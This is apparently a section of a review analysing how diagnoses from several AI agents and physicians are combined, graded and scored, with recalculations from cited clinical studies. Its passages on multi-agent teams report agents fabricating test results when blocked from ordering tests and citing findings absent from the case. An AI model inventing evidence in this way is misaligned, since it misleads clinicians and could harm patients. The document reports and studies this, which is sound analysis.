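The at-least-one-correct rate also follows from the published figures. A physician and the AI disagreed on 22.9% of X-rays, and on a yes-or-no question exactly one of two disagreeing readers is right. Given their separate accuracies, both must have been right on 71.3%. At least one was right on 94.2%, about seven points above the accuracy of the best combination. The researchers also tested a realistic way to choose between conflicting answers, in which a second physician decided whenever the first disagreed with the AI. This method reached 87.1% accuracy, the same as the weighted average, and required 22.9% more physician readings than having one physician read every X-ray.

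### Grading errors

When agents write a diagnosis in their own words, the grader, often a language model, can make mistakes. The at-least-one-correct rule makes accepting wrong answers more harmful. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of three wrong answers is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. With ten wrong answers, the chance is 40.1%.

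These errors also widen the oracle gap. Suppose each of three agents is right in 40 of 100 cases, and at least one is right in 60. With the same 5% error rate, each agent's score rises by three cases on average, but the at-least-one-correct score rises by almost six. If the agents give the same wrong answer, the grader will probably mark all three the same way, and the increase will be smaller.

Wrongly rejecting right answers affects the score less than wrongly accepting wrong ones. A grader that rejects 10% of right answers lowers a single agent's score by a tenth. But if all three agents are right and the grader's errors are independent, it rejects all three only 0.1% of the time. The at-least-one rule therefore hides much of the effect of a strict grader and magnifies the effect of a lenient one.

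When the Microsoft grader disagreed with physicians, it was usually too strict. It scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely unchanged. Nori and colleagues had physicians grade 56 diagnoses from their AI system and 56 from human doctors. The kappa between the physicians and the grader was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The physicians disagreed with the grader on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those they thought it had rejected a correct answer. At most one was a false acceptance, so this grader's false acceptance rate may be well below the 5% in the example, although 112 diagnoses are too few to measure such a small rate precisely.

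A grader in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) made the opposite error. It had to decide whether a text stated that a patient had a particular disease. In a sample of 300 texts, it marked 51 as stating the disease, and a human checker disagreed with 19 of those. It never missed a text that did state the disease. Most of its errors came from texts that mentioned only symptoms. Grading a diagnosis is a different task, but a similar grader could credit an agent that described the patient's symptoms without naming the disease.

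The same grader can be lenient on one set of cases and strict on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared three leading models as graders with physicians. GPT-5 was the most lenient of the three on cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, but on another set of diagnostic cases its scores averaged 59%, while the physicians' averaged 74%. No model agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with each other on all five tasks.

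Human graders are also imperfect. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of language models and a second human panel re-scored diagnoses that expert panels had already scored. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.40 for the second panel, which re-scored only 30 cases.

*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) applied an at-least-one rule to the grader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded diagnoses, and two clinicians checked each grade. The model agreed with an individual clinician 83.2% of the time on average, with at least one of the two 95.6% of the time, and with both 70.7% of the time.

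The difference between the last two figures, 24.9 points, is the share of grades on which the clinicians disagreed with each other. In those cases one clinician said the diagnosis matched and the other said it did not, so the model was certain to agree with one of them. Random grading would have earned the same 24.9 points. The 83.2% is the better guide to how far to trust the model's grades.

Some disagreements are about how specific a diagnosis should be. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose reference diagnosis was primary Sjögren syndrome, an autoimmune disease. The models' answer added a lymphoma caused by the disease, and the automated grader marked it wrong. A doctor reviewing the case accepted the answer because the patient's night sweats supported it. Under the Microsoft rules, a correct complication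 of the reference disease can earn full marks, but an unrelated extra diagnosis makes the answer count as wrong.

Yuan and colleagues also graded the same rare-disease cases with a program that matches each answer to the most similar name in a catalogue of diseases. Their best team of models ranked the right disease first in 39.31% of cases when the language model graded the answers and the doctor corrected its grades, but in 22.99% when the program graded them. Much of the difference came from diseases with two names, one based on the gene and one on the symptoms, which the program failed to match. The same team came first under both graders, so the comparison between teams was more reliable than either percentage.

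### How the choice of cases affects the score

Published diagnostic puzzles always have a disease to find. Nori and colleagues used 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. On a set of cases like this, the any-alarm rule would appear to have no drawback. The three readers in the screening example would score 99.9%, and a program that raised an alarm for every patient would score 100%.

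*SUP-MIMIC* (2026), whose test cases include healthy people, found that nearly all models recognized healthy cases much more reliably than diseased ones. A test set that contains only ill patients cannot show whether a model is more prone to miss disease or to see it where there is none.

Journals also choose cases because they are difficult. The 21 general physicians in the Microsoft study, working without colleagues, reference books or search engines, were right only 19.9% of the time. Agents can disagree more on difficult cases, so the oracle gap can be large. If the gap is 20 points on difficult cases, but these make up only a tenth of a clinic's patients and every agent diagnoses the rest correctly, the gap for the whole clinic is two points. Agents also give more wrong answers on difficult cases, so a lenient grader has more chances to accept one.

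Models may also have memorized published cases, and under the at-least-one-correct rule, it is enough for one model to have memorized the answer. If each of three models has memorized a different tenth of the cases, memorization alone gives the group a score of 30%.

Nori and colleagues checked for memorization by setting aside their 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended. Their system did about as well on these as on the older cases, which suggests that memorization did not explain its results. Yuan and colleagues used only cases from 2024 in one of their tests, but their models date from 2025, so the training data could still have included some of those cases. Gaber and colleagues avoided journal cases by using 2,000 records from a hospital emergency department, which are not openly available online. Such records also include more of the ordinary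 illnesses that doctors see every day.

### When a wide net is worth its false alarms

False alarms matter less when a missed disease is deadly and a cheap test can confirm it. A teaching page from Ohio State University, *Diagnostic Testing in Parallel*, recommends the any-alarm rule to veterinarians when missing a disease has serious consequences. Doctors take a similar approach to HIV. They start with a highly sensitive test and then give a more specific one to people who test positive, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains.

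Suppose everyone who gets an alarm in the screening example then takes a confirming test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, whose errors are unrelated to the readers'. With the any-alarm rule, 2,783 people take the test. It confirms the disease in about 99 of the 100 ill people and reduces the false alarms from 2,683 to 27. With only one reader, 1,080 people take the test, which confirms about 89 cases and leaves ten false alarms.

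The wider net therefore finds about ten more ill people but requires 1,703 more tests, or 174 for each additional person found. With a $10 blood test, that is $1,740 per person, which may be a good price for catching a deadly disease early. With a $1,000 biopsy, it is $174,000, and many healthy people undergo an unnecessary procedure.

The argument is strongest when all the agents are looking for the same disease, so that one test can confirm it. The confirming test must also be able to detect the disease in the cases that were flagged. In the London study, two more people reviewed the mammograms as the confirming step, and they dismissed most of the additional early cancers that the AI had flagged.

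## AI systems that turn several opinions into one diagnosis

A clinic that consults several agents still has to record one diagnosis in the patient's file. Some systems apply a fixed rule to the agents' separate answers. Others let the agents read and debate each other's answers, then have a supervising model decide. Researchers grade the final output as they would a single agent's answer, so these studies measure team accuracy. Several studies also publish enough detail to count the cases in which at least one agent was correct but the final diagnosis was wrong.

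### Merging ranked lists by a fixed rule

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* used 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise on written cases. Physicians had answered these cases 40,762 times, giving either a single disease or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses in order. All five models are now more than two years old.

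A program first matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis. The merging rule then had three steps:

1. Give each disease on an agent's list a score of 1 divided by its rank, so first place earns 1, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3.
2. Multiply the score by the agent's weight, which depends on how well that agent did on a separate fifth of the cases. An agent gains weight when it is right, and gains more when the others are wrong.
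3. Add up each disease's scores across all agents and rank the diseases by their totals.

All physicians shared one weight, because many had answered too few cases for the researchers to rate them individually.

Suppose a physician and two models give these lists for the patient with swollen lymph nodes:

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | lymphoma | sarcoidosis | – |
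| Model 1 | sarcoidosis | tuberculosis | lymphoma |
| Model 2 | tuberculosis | lymphoma | – |

With equal weights, lymphoma scores 1 + 1/3 + 1/2, or 1.83, and the other two diseases score 1.5 each. The team answers lymphoma, although only the physician ranked it first. If each model has twice the physician's weight, tuberculosis wins with 3 points to lymphoma's 2.67. Unlike the oracle, this rule works before the biopsy result arrives, because it needs only records of the agents' accuracy on earlier cases.

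Groups that mixed physicians and models did best. Adding one physician improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. Merging the five models helped less. The merged list included the right disease in its top five more often than any single model's list did. But it ranked the right disease first only about as often as the best model did, so merging gained little when the models had to commit to one diagnosis.

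Physicians helped because they often named diseases the models had missed. Individual physicians named the right disease in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed and ranked it first in 20% to 26%. Groups of five physicians named it in 55% to 65%. The models were less help to these groups. When a group missed the disease, a model listed it in only 17% to 32% of cases.

Under the rule, a physician's correct answer must still outscore the other answers. With the doubled weights in the example, a disease that only the physician names scores at most 1, while a disease that both models rank second scores 2. The rule works on average because wrong answers tend to be spread over many diseases, while the scores for the correct disease add up. Physicians and models rarely made the same mistake, but models often made the same mistakes as each other.

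The result is a real team accuracy, obtained with a rule that a clinic could use. It doesn't measure how accurate physicians are with a model's help, because the researchers merged the answers afterwards and no physician saw a model's list. They suggest that future studies test whether the merged list changes a physician's final diagnosis. They also regard the improvement as an upper bound on the gain in practice, since the platform's editors may favour instructive cases over very common or very difficult ones.

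### Three models and a supervisor

Yuan and colleagues let their agents talk to each other. Three models play doctors and a fourth supervises them:

1. The supervisor presents the case.
2. The doctors answer in a fixed order. Each reads the conversation so far and gives a ranked list of diagnoses with brief reasons.
3. The supervisor points out disagreements and asks the doctors to respond.
4. The discussion continues until the supervisor decides that the list has settled, or until it reaches 13 turns.
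5. The supervisor writes the final list, which the researchers grade.

The study compared single models with two kinds of team. In a same-model team, one model played all three doctors. The mixed team had one doctor each from OpenAI (o4-mini), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude 4.5 Sonnet). All the doctors received the same instructions, with no assigned roles such as radiologist or sceptic. In the main tests, o4-mini supervised every team.

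One test used 165 difficult case reports from DiagnosisArena, a collection drawn from leading medical journals. The case counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Who diagnosed | Right disease first (of 165) | Share | Right disease in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 53 | 32.12% | 46.06% |
| Gemini alone | 33 | 20.00% | 31.51% |
| Claude alone | 32 | 19.39% | 29.70% |
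| Three o4-mini doctors | 59 | 35.76% | 47.88% |
| Three Gemini doctors | 56 | 33.94% | 44.24% |
| Three Claude doctors | 54 | 32.73% | 45.45% |
| Mixed team | 60 | 36.36% | 49.09% |

The mixed team got seven more cases right than the best single model, while three copies of o4-mini got six more right. The mixed team's one-case lead over the three copies is far too small to show that using different vendors helped.

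The Gemini and Claude teams improved the most, each getting more than 20 more cases right than the same model alone. Discussion may not explain all of this gain, because o4-mini, a model from another company and the strongest of the three on this test, supervised both teams. It read the case, challenged the doctors and wrote the final list.

In a smaller test on MME, a set of 40 rare-disease cases, three o4-mini doctors ranked the right disease first in six cases when o4-mini supervised them and in 13 when Gemini did. The mixed team's results varied less, with 16 or 17 cases right under each of three supervisors, compared with 11 to 14 for the best same-model team. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the variety of doctors, not from the supervisor. That fits the mixed team's results, but the o4-mini team did much better when only its supervisor changed.

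MME is part of RareBench, a larger collection of rare-disease cases. Across the three parts the researchers used, the mixed team ranked the right disease first slightly more often than Gemini alone (39.31% versus 37.58%). In the largest part, with 370 cases, the team ranked it first slightly less often (35.69% versus 36.24%) but included it in the top ten more often (57.22% versus 53.95%). As with the merged lists, the team was better at keeping the right disease on the list than at putting it first.

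Discussion among copies of one model sometimes made the results worse. On the 88 cases in HMS, another part of RareBench, Gemini alone listed the right disease in its top ten 62 times, while three Gemini agents acting as doctors did so 52 times. Yuan and colleagues suggest that identical agents reinforce each other's mistakes and drift away from a correct first idea.

### How close the team came to the union of its members

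To see what the mixed team gained and lost, Yuan and colleagues compared it with the best single model and the best same-model team on each set of cases. For each baseline, they counted the cases that both systems got right, that only the baseline got right, that only the mixed team got right, and that neither got right. An answer counted as right if the correct disease appeared in the top ten, or in the top five on DiagnosisArena. The losses are therefore cases in which the mixed team left the correct disease off the list, which is worse than ranking it second instead of first.

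Outside MME, the baseline was right and the mixed team wrong in 6.82% to 14.1% of cases. The lowest rate was on HMS, at six of 88 cases. The team's gains usually exceeded its losses, but the net result doesn't show how many correct answers it discarded. On HMS, the mixed team and the team of three o4-mini doctors each listed the right disease in 68 cases, so the mixed team gained as many cases as it lost.

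On MME, the paper reports that the mixed team gained 22.5% of cases (nine of 40) over the strongest single model and lost none. By this measure, the strongest single model was Gemini, which was right in 19 cases, compared with 17 for Claude and 26 for the mixed team. Gaining nine cases and losing none would bring Claude's 17 to 26, but a gain of nine over Gemini would mean the team had also lost two. The reported result therefore seems to compare the team with Claude, the weaker of the two models.

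Yuan and colleagues propose that mixed teams succeed by "approximating the union of individual model capabilities". The at-least-one-correct rate measures the size of that union, but they do not report it. A team that matched this rate would get every case right that any of its members got right, so losses of up to 14.1% against a single baseline count against the idea.

The published figures for MME allow a closer check because they include the Jaccard index for each pair of same-model teams, which is the number of cases both teams got right divided by the number at least one got right. Readers can use the index and each team's score to calculate how many cases both teams got right.

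| Same-model teams | Cases right (of 40) | Jaccard index | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and Gemini | 14 and 19 | 0.269 | 7 |
| o4-mini and Claude | 14 and 23 | 0.233 | 7 |
| Gemini and Claude | 19 and 23 | 0.750 | 18 |

The Gemini team diagnosed 19 cases correctly and the Claude team 23, with 18 in common, so together they cover 24 cases. Because the Claude team missed only one of the Gemini team's correct cases, it also got at least six of the seven cases that the Gemini and o4-mini teams both diagnosed correctly. The o4-mini team therefore adds six or seven new cases, for a total of 30 or 31. The at-least-one-correct rate is then 75.0% or 77.5%, compared with 65.0% for the mixed team.

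The mixed team also missed four of the 14 cases that the o4-mini team got right. This count is inferred from coverage, which Yuan and colleagues define as the share of one team's correct cases that the other team also gets right. They report a difference of 32.97 percentage points between the two directions, which fits only if both teams got the same ten cases right (10/14 − 10/26 = 0.3297, where 26 is the mixed team's number of correct cases).

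However, these unions combine whole teams, while the claim is about individual models. Gemini and Claude alone were both right in 13 MME cases, so at least one of them was right in 23. Adding o4-mini, which was right in 11, brings the union to between 23 and 34. The mixed team's 26 is within that range, so the published figures are not enough to tell whether it matched the union of its members.

### Councils that rank each other's answers

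When agents answer in turn during a discussion, it is hard to tell what each would have answered independently. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* by having every agent commit to an answer first. They tested 12 models on 100 written cases of eye disease, grouping them into three councils of four: leading commercial models, faster commercial models and open-source models.

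Each of the four models first diagnosed the case without seeing the others' answers. It then ranked all four answers, including its own, without knowing which model had written which. One of the four, the chair, then read the answers and rankings and wrote the council's diagnosis. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded everything.

The councils were 4.25, 9.5 and 7.75 percentage points more accurate than the average of their members. All three differences were statistically significant, but weak members lower the average. The table therefore also gives the best member's accuracy and the rate at which at least one member was correct. The study does not report the latter rate, but its counts of shared and separate successes narrow it to a small range.

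| Council | Members' average | Best member | Council | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial | 90.8% | 95% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 95% | 98–100% |
| Fast commercial | 86.5% | 95% (GPT-5.2) | 96% | 98–100% |
| Open-source | 83.2% | 92% (Kimi K2) | 91% | 92–95% |

The range for the leading models follows from the results of two members. GPT-5.2 Pro was right in 94 cases, and the council was right in all of those. Gemini 3 Pro was right in four cases that the council got wrong, so none of these are among the 94, and at least one member was right in 98 or more cases. The same reasoning gives at least 98 for the fast models. For the open-source models, the minimum is the 92 cases that Kimi K2 got right. The members gave no more than four correct answers in the cases the council got wrong, so at least one member was right in no more than 95% of cases.

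Compared with its best member, one council diagnosed the same number of cases correctly, one diagnosed one more and one diagnosed one fewer. The leading models' council made five errors, and in at least four of them a member had given the right diagnosis. In at least five of the open-source council's nine errors, every member was wrong, so a better chair could not have found the answer by choosing among the members' diagnoses.

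The comparison with the best member is somewhat harsh on the councils, because a hospital would have to know in advance which model was best, and here the ranking comes from the same 100 cases used for the comparison. The councils did about as well as the best member without anyone having to identify it. When Misaghi and colleagues had a second model, o4-mini, regrade all the answers, the councils beat their best members by two, two and one cases, still too little to distinguish from luck.

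The grader also judged whether following an answer could harm the patient. Answers were potentially harmful in 10% of cases for the leading council, 16% for the fast council and 22% for the open-source council, well below their members' averages of 22.5%, 31.8% and 38.5%. But GPT-5.2 Pro alone gave potentially harmful answers in only 7% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 9%, so each was safer than its council. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker members can dilute a strong model's answer. The open-source council was safer than any of its members. These figures are less certain than those for correct diagnoses because the two graders agreed much less about harm.

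### How discussions lose correct answers

Yuan and colleagues describe a case in which the mixed team lost a correct diagnosis during discussion. The patient had stretch marks, high blood fats and signs of kidney damage. The reference diagnosis was focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters. o4-mini went first and ranked this disease first. Gemini moved it down to sixth. Claude left it out and favoured hormonal and metabolic disorders, which also explained the stretch marks and blood fats. On its next turn, o4-mini dropped the disease from its own list, and the final list did not include it. A team of three o4-mini agents kept it first throughout.

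Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for such failures on a much larger scale. They ran six published multi-agent systems on six sets of medical questions, three with text only and three with images. They tested each system with four different models, using the same model for every agent within a run. Nearly every combination used 100 questions, for a total of about 14,400 discussions. All the questions were multiple-choice, and not all asked for a diagnosis.

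They also gave the same questions to each model on its own. Their results table has 144 comparisons between a multi-agent system and the single model it was built from. The system scored higher in 57, the same in 17 and lower in 70. Many of the differences are only a few questions and could be chance, but overall there is no sign that discussion among copies of one model reliably helps. Results also varied by task. All six systems built from Gemini 3 Flash beat its score of 66% on a set of expert-level questions, while all six built from GPT-5.2 scored below its 77% on questions about research abstracts.

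One of the six was the Multi-Agent Conversation framework, which Yuan and colleagues adapted for their own teams. It beat the single model in 10 of 24 comparisons and did worse in 11.

Zhu and colleagues had another model check the agents' discussions at fixed points for ten kinds of failure. In 5.11% of cases, a minority of the agents had the correct answer, but the final answer followed the incorrect majority. In one such case, an agent playing a radiologist identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but two others called them normal and the system's conclusion followed theirs.

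This failure occurred at under 4% of the points checked in the first round, but at 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. Longer discussion may not have caused the increase. Several of the systems stop as soon as the agents agree, so the later rounds contain mostly disputed cases, which are more likely to have a correct minority.

Other failures were more common. In 98.42% of cases, agents at some point repeated earlier views without adding anything new, and in 28.76% the final step accepted an answer because of the agent's role, such as "radiologist", without checking it against the case. These rates are probably too high, because medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged failures they reviewed. They found only six failures among 200 points that the auditing model had passed as sound.

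The auditing model also found that in 16.63% of cases, an agent had reported something that was not in the text or image. In one pathology question, the first agent chose the correct answer but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that mistake, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer.

Something similar seems to have happened in a case that Yuan and colleagues present as a success. The patient had a small jaw, a high palate and an abnormally shaped chest. The first doctor missed the reference diagnosis, cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a rare disorder that causes gaps in the ribs. The second doctor suggested it, and all three doctors eventually ranked it first. The paper's summary of the case mentions rib gaps, but the message that opens the discussion lists only an abnormal chest shape.

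In the published transcript, an agent first mentions rib gaps as a textbook feature of the syndrome. The second doctor then treats them as a finding in this patient, the third calls them decisive, and the supervisor cites them in its conclusion. The team reached the right diagnosis, but some of its evidence appears to have come from the agents themselves. Scoring only the final answer would give this case the same credit as a correct diagnosis based on sound reasoning.

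### Teams that divide the work

Some systems give each agent a different task instead of asking all of them for a diagnosis. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on hospital records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. One agent orders examinations and tests, a second marks each laboratory value as high, normal or low, and a third names the disease.

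The researchers first tried eight models on all three tasks, using half of the cases, and picked the best model for each task. They then tested this team, 25 other teams, and each of the eight models working alone on the other 1,190 cases.

| System | Orders tests | Reads laboratory values | Names the disease | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for each task | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.65% |
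| Most accurate team | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 77.39% |
| Most accurate single model | one model | same model | same model | 75.63% |

The team with the best model for each task was almost ten points less accurate than the best team, and eight points less accurate than the best model working alone. Part of the problem was how Bedi and colleagues chose the model that ordered tests. They chose the one that covered the largest number of recommended test types per test ordered, a measure that favors models that order few tests. Across all the systems, this measure had almost no relationship with diagnostic accuracy.

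GPT-4o did best on that measure, but it sometimes stopped before ordering an essential scan. Gemini then tried to order more tests, as it had been free to do when it was selected as the diagnostician. This time the system did not allow it, and Gemini made up the results. The team invented test results for 165 patients, compared with five for the most accurate team.

In 174 cases, the most accurate team was right and the team of best models was wrong. The team of best models had invented results in 81 of these and gathered too little information in 63. The published accuracies imply that only the team of best models was right in another 58 cases. At least one of the two teams was therefore right in 979 cases, or 82.3%, which is about five percentage points above the most accurate team alone, even though the team of best models regularly made up evidence.

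Teams of three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for teams built from one model. This runs against the case for mixing vendors, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The result also comes from a different kind of teamwork, a relay in which the last agent depends on what the others pass on and no second opinion is available to correct it.

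Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the simulated panel that Nori and colleagues tested, also divides the work, but a single model plays all five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, a second chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth tracks the cost and a fifth checks for mistakes. The panel then gives one final diagnosis.

In the version published in *Science* in October 2026, that diagnosis was right in about 83% of the 304 journal cases. There is no at-least-one-correct rate to compare this team accuracy with, because the roles do not each propose a separate diagnosis. In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the roles and 81.9% with them when the panel had no spending limit, so most of the accuracy came from the model.

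MAI-DxO, working without a physician, scored more than 60 percentage points higher than the physicians in the study, who averaged about 20% without its help. The study did not test how accurate a physician would be with MAI-DxO's help.

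## What happens when physicians work with AI

A physician who reads an AI system's answer may adopt it, overlook it, or give up her own correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Studies that merge ranked lists or let AI agents debate can't show how often each of these happens, because no physician has to decide what to do with the answers. Only experiments with real users can. The most informative ones record the physician's answer before and after she sees the AI's, so that readers can count how many of the AI's correct answers reached the final diagnosis.

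### Two trials with the same six cases

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases are unpublished, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized them.

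The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had refined. Goh and colleagues suggested that hospitals could train physicians to write better prompts, or build good prompts into the software.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried the second idea. They used the same six cases and the same scoring, but gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions that made it follow a fixed procedure with each clinician. The 70 clinicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine, took part between December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of two procedures:

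- **AI first.** The clinician pastes the case into the system and reads the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing her own (27 clinicians).
- **AI second.** The clinician first answers with her usual resources, then pastes in the case together with her answers and reads the AI's analysis (43 clinicians).

The AI could then write a synthesis of the two opinions in a table that listed each possible diagnosis, who had proposed it (the clinician, the AI or both), and a summary of the evidence for and against it. The AI-second group saw the synthesis automatically, and the AI-first group could ask for it. Clinicians could also question the AI before submitting their final answers.

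| Who answered | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with usual resources | 146 | 75% |
| Clinicians, AI second | 146 | 82% |
| Clinicians, AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

Clinicians scored significantly higher with either procedure than with the usual resources. The two procedures did not differ significantly from each other or from the AI alone, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points between the procedures. The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which matches the AI's median score of 89.5%. The AI's average score of 87% is the fairer comparison, because the clinicians' scores are also averages.

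The study had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so the group's seven-point gain compares the same people before and after using AI. Some of the gain may come from looking at each case twice.

Clinicians without AI scored about the same in both trials, as did GPT-4 alone, so Everett and colleagues credit the larger improvement to the new procedure. Experience with AI may also have helped, since only 8% of their clinicians were new to generative AI, compared with 32% of participants in the earlier trial.

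### What a reasoning score counts

In both trials, clinicians listed three possible diagnoses for each case, gave the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Physicians graded the answers out of 19 points without knowing who had written them, so these percentages are shares of points, not of cases solved.

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
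| Evidence for each diagnosis | 6 |
| Evidence against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

A clinician who gets everything right except the final diagnosis scores 17 out of 19, or 89%, higher than any group's average in the second trial. A clinician who names the right disease and the right next steps but earns only half the points for evidence scores 13, or 68%.

An average score doesn't show whether each case was diagnosed correctly, so it can't be used to calculate how often at least one agent was correct. Putting 75% and 87% into the formula for independent agents gives 97%, but that figure would not describe any set of patients.

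In the trial's AI-second group, the AI raised the part of the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, worth four points, in 52 of the 146 cases and lowered it in 12. The increases added 102 points in total, and the decreases removed 13. Perfect scores on this part rose from 61 to 88. A perfect score requires the most correct final diagnosis, so at least 60% of the cases ended with it. The true share is probably higher, because a clinician with the right disease could still lose a point on the next steps.

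The AI's opinion was also less independent than the design intended. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently, even when it had already received the clinician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. An AI that repeats a clinician's diagnoses is less likely to supply the correct one if she missed it, so showing it her answers can lower the at-least-one-correct rate before she makes any choice.

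### Counting every change of mind

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it relied on. They scored each answer as right or wrong. The questions came mainly from medical exam collections and covered treatment as well as diagnosis, so the results describe dermatology decisions in general.

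The physicians were right in 70.8% of 736 decisions before seeing CORA's answer and in 82.6% afterwards. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

The paper also reports how often physicians took CORA's advice when only the physician or only CORA was right. Together, these counts show the outcome of every decision.

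| Who was right at first | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and CORA | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | **736** | **608** |

At least one of the two was right in 692 decisions (94.0%), and CORA's own answer was right in 644 (87.5%). The assisted physicians were right in 608, which is 84 fewer than the at-least-one-correct count and 36 fewer than if they had always accepted CORA's answer.

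CORA had gotten most of the 84 lost answers right. Physicians kept their own wrong answer, or chose another wrong one, in 61 of the 171 decisions where only CORA was right. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 17 of the 48 decisions where only they were right. In the remaining six cases, both had been right and the physician still switched to a wrong option. Physicians lost more than three times as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice, although the count does not show which mistakes would have harmed patients more.

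The physicians chose correctly in 141 of the 219 split cases (64%). This was better than chance, but they would have needed 171 (78%) to match CORA. They also never reached the right answer when both had started out wrong, so in this experiment the at-least-one-correct rate was an upper limit on their accuracy.

The quoted passages strongly influenced the physicians' choices. Before giving a final answer, each physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer.

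| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Only CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Only the physician right: physician kept her answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was reasonable for physicians to use the passages as a guide, because CORA was right more often when the passages seemed to support its answer. But a passage can discuss the right disease without establishing the answer. When such a passage accompanied a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers came with convincing passages.

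The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the 110 corrections might have happened anyway, although all of them were on questions that CORA had answered correctly.

### Seeing the AI's answer before or after one's own

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using PULSE, a medical language model that also searches the research literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. A case counted as solved if the first-choice diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis. PULSE solved 47 cases (57.3%), a senior specialist solved 54 (65.9%), and five junior specialists solved an average of 28 each (34.6%).

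The five junior specialists then read PULSE's output and could revise their diagnoses. Each corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses and finished with between 39 and 46 correct. All five improved, but none reached PULSE's 47. In their final answers, each specialist correctly diagnosed most of the cases PULSE got right, between 37 and 43 of the 47.

The specialists also changed some correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The percentages imply that one specialist started with 29 right and 53 wrong, then corrected 25 of the wrong ones. Keeping all 29 correct diagnoses would have brought the total to 54, but nobody in the group finished with more than 46, so this specialist must have changed at least eight from right to wrong. The same calculation for all five specialists gives at least 104 corrections and at least 23 losses in 410 diagnoses.

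Another three junior specialists and three residents (physicians still in training) saw PULSE's output with each case from the start. The specialists solved between 37 and 49 cases and the residents between 40 and 51, so the best resident did better than PULSE alone. Residents without AI averaged 23.4%, or about 19 cases.

| When physicians saw PULSE's output | Cases solved | Physician and PULSE not both right or both wrong |
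|---|---|---|
| After their own diagnosis (5 physicians) | 39 to 46 | 5 to 12 cases |
| From the start (6 physicians) | 37 to 51 | 10 to 30 cases |

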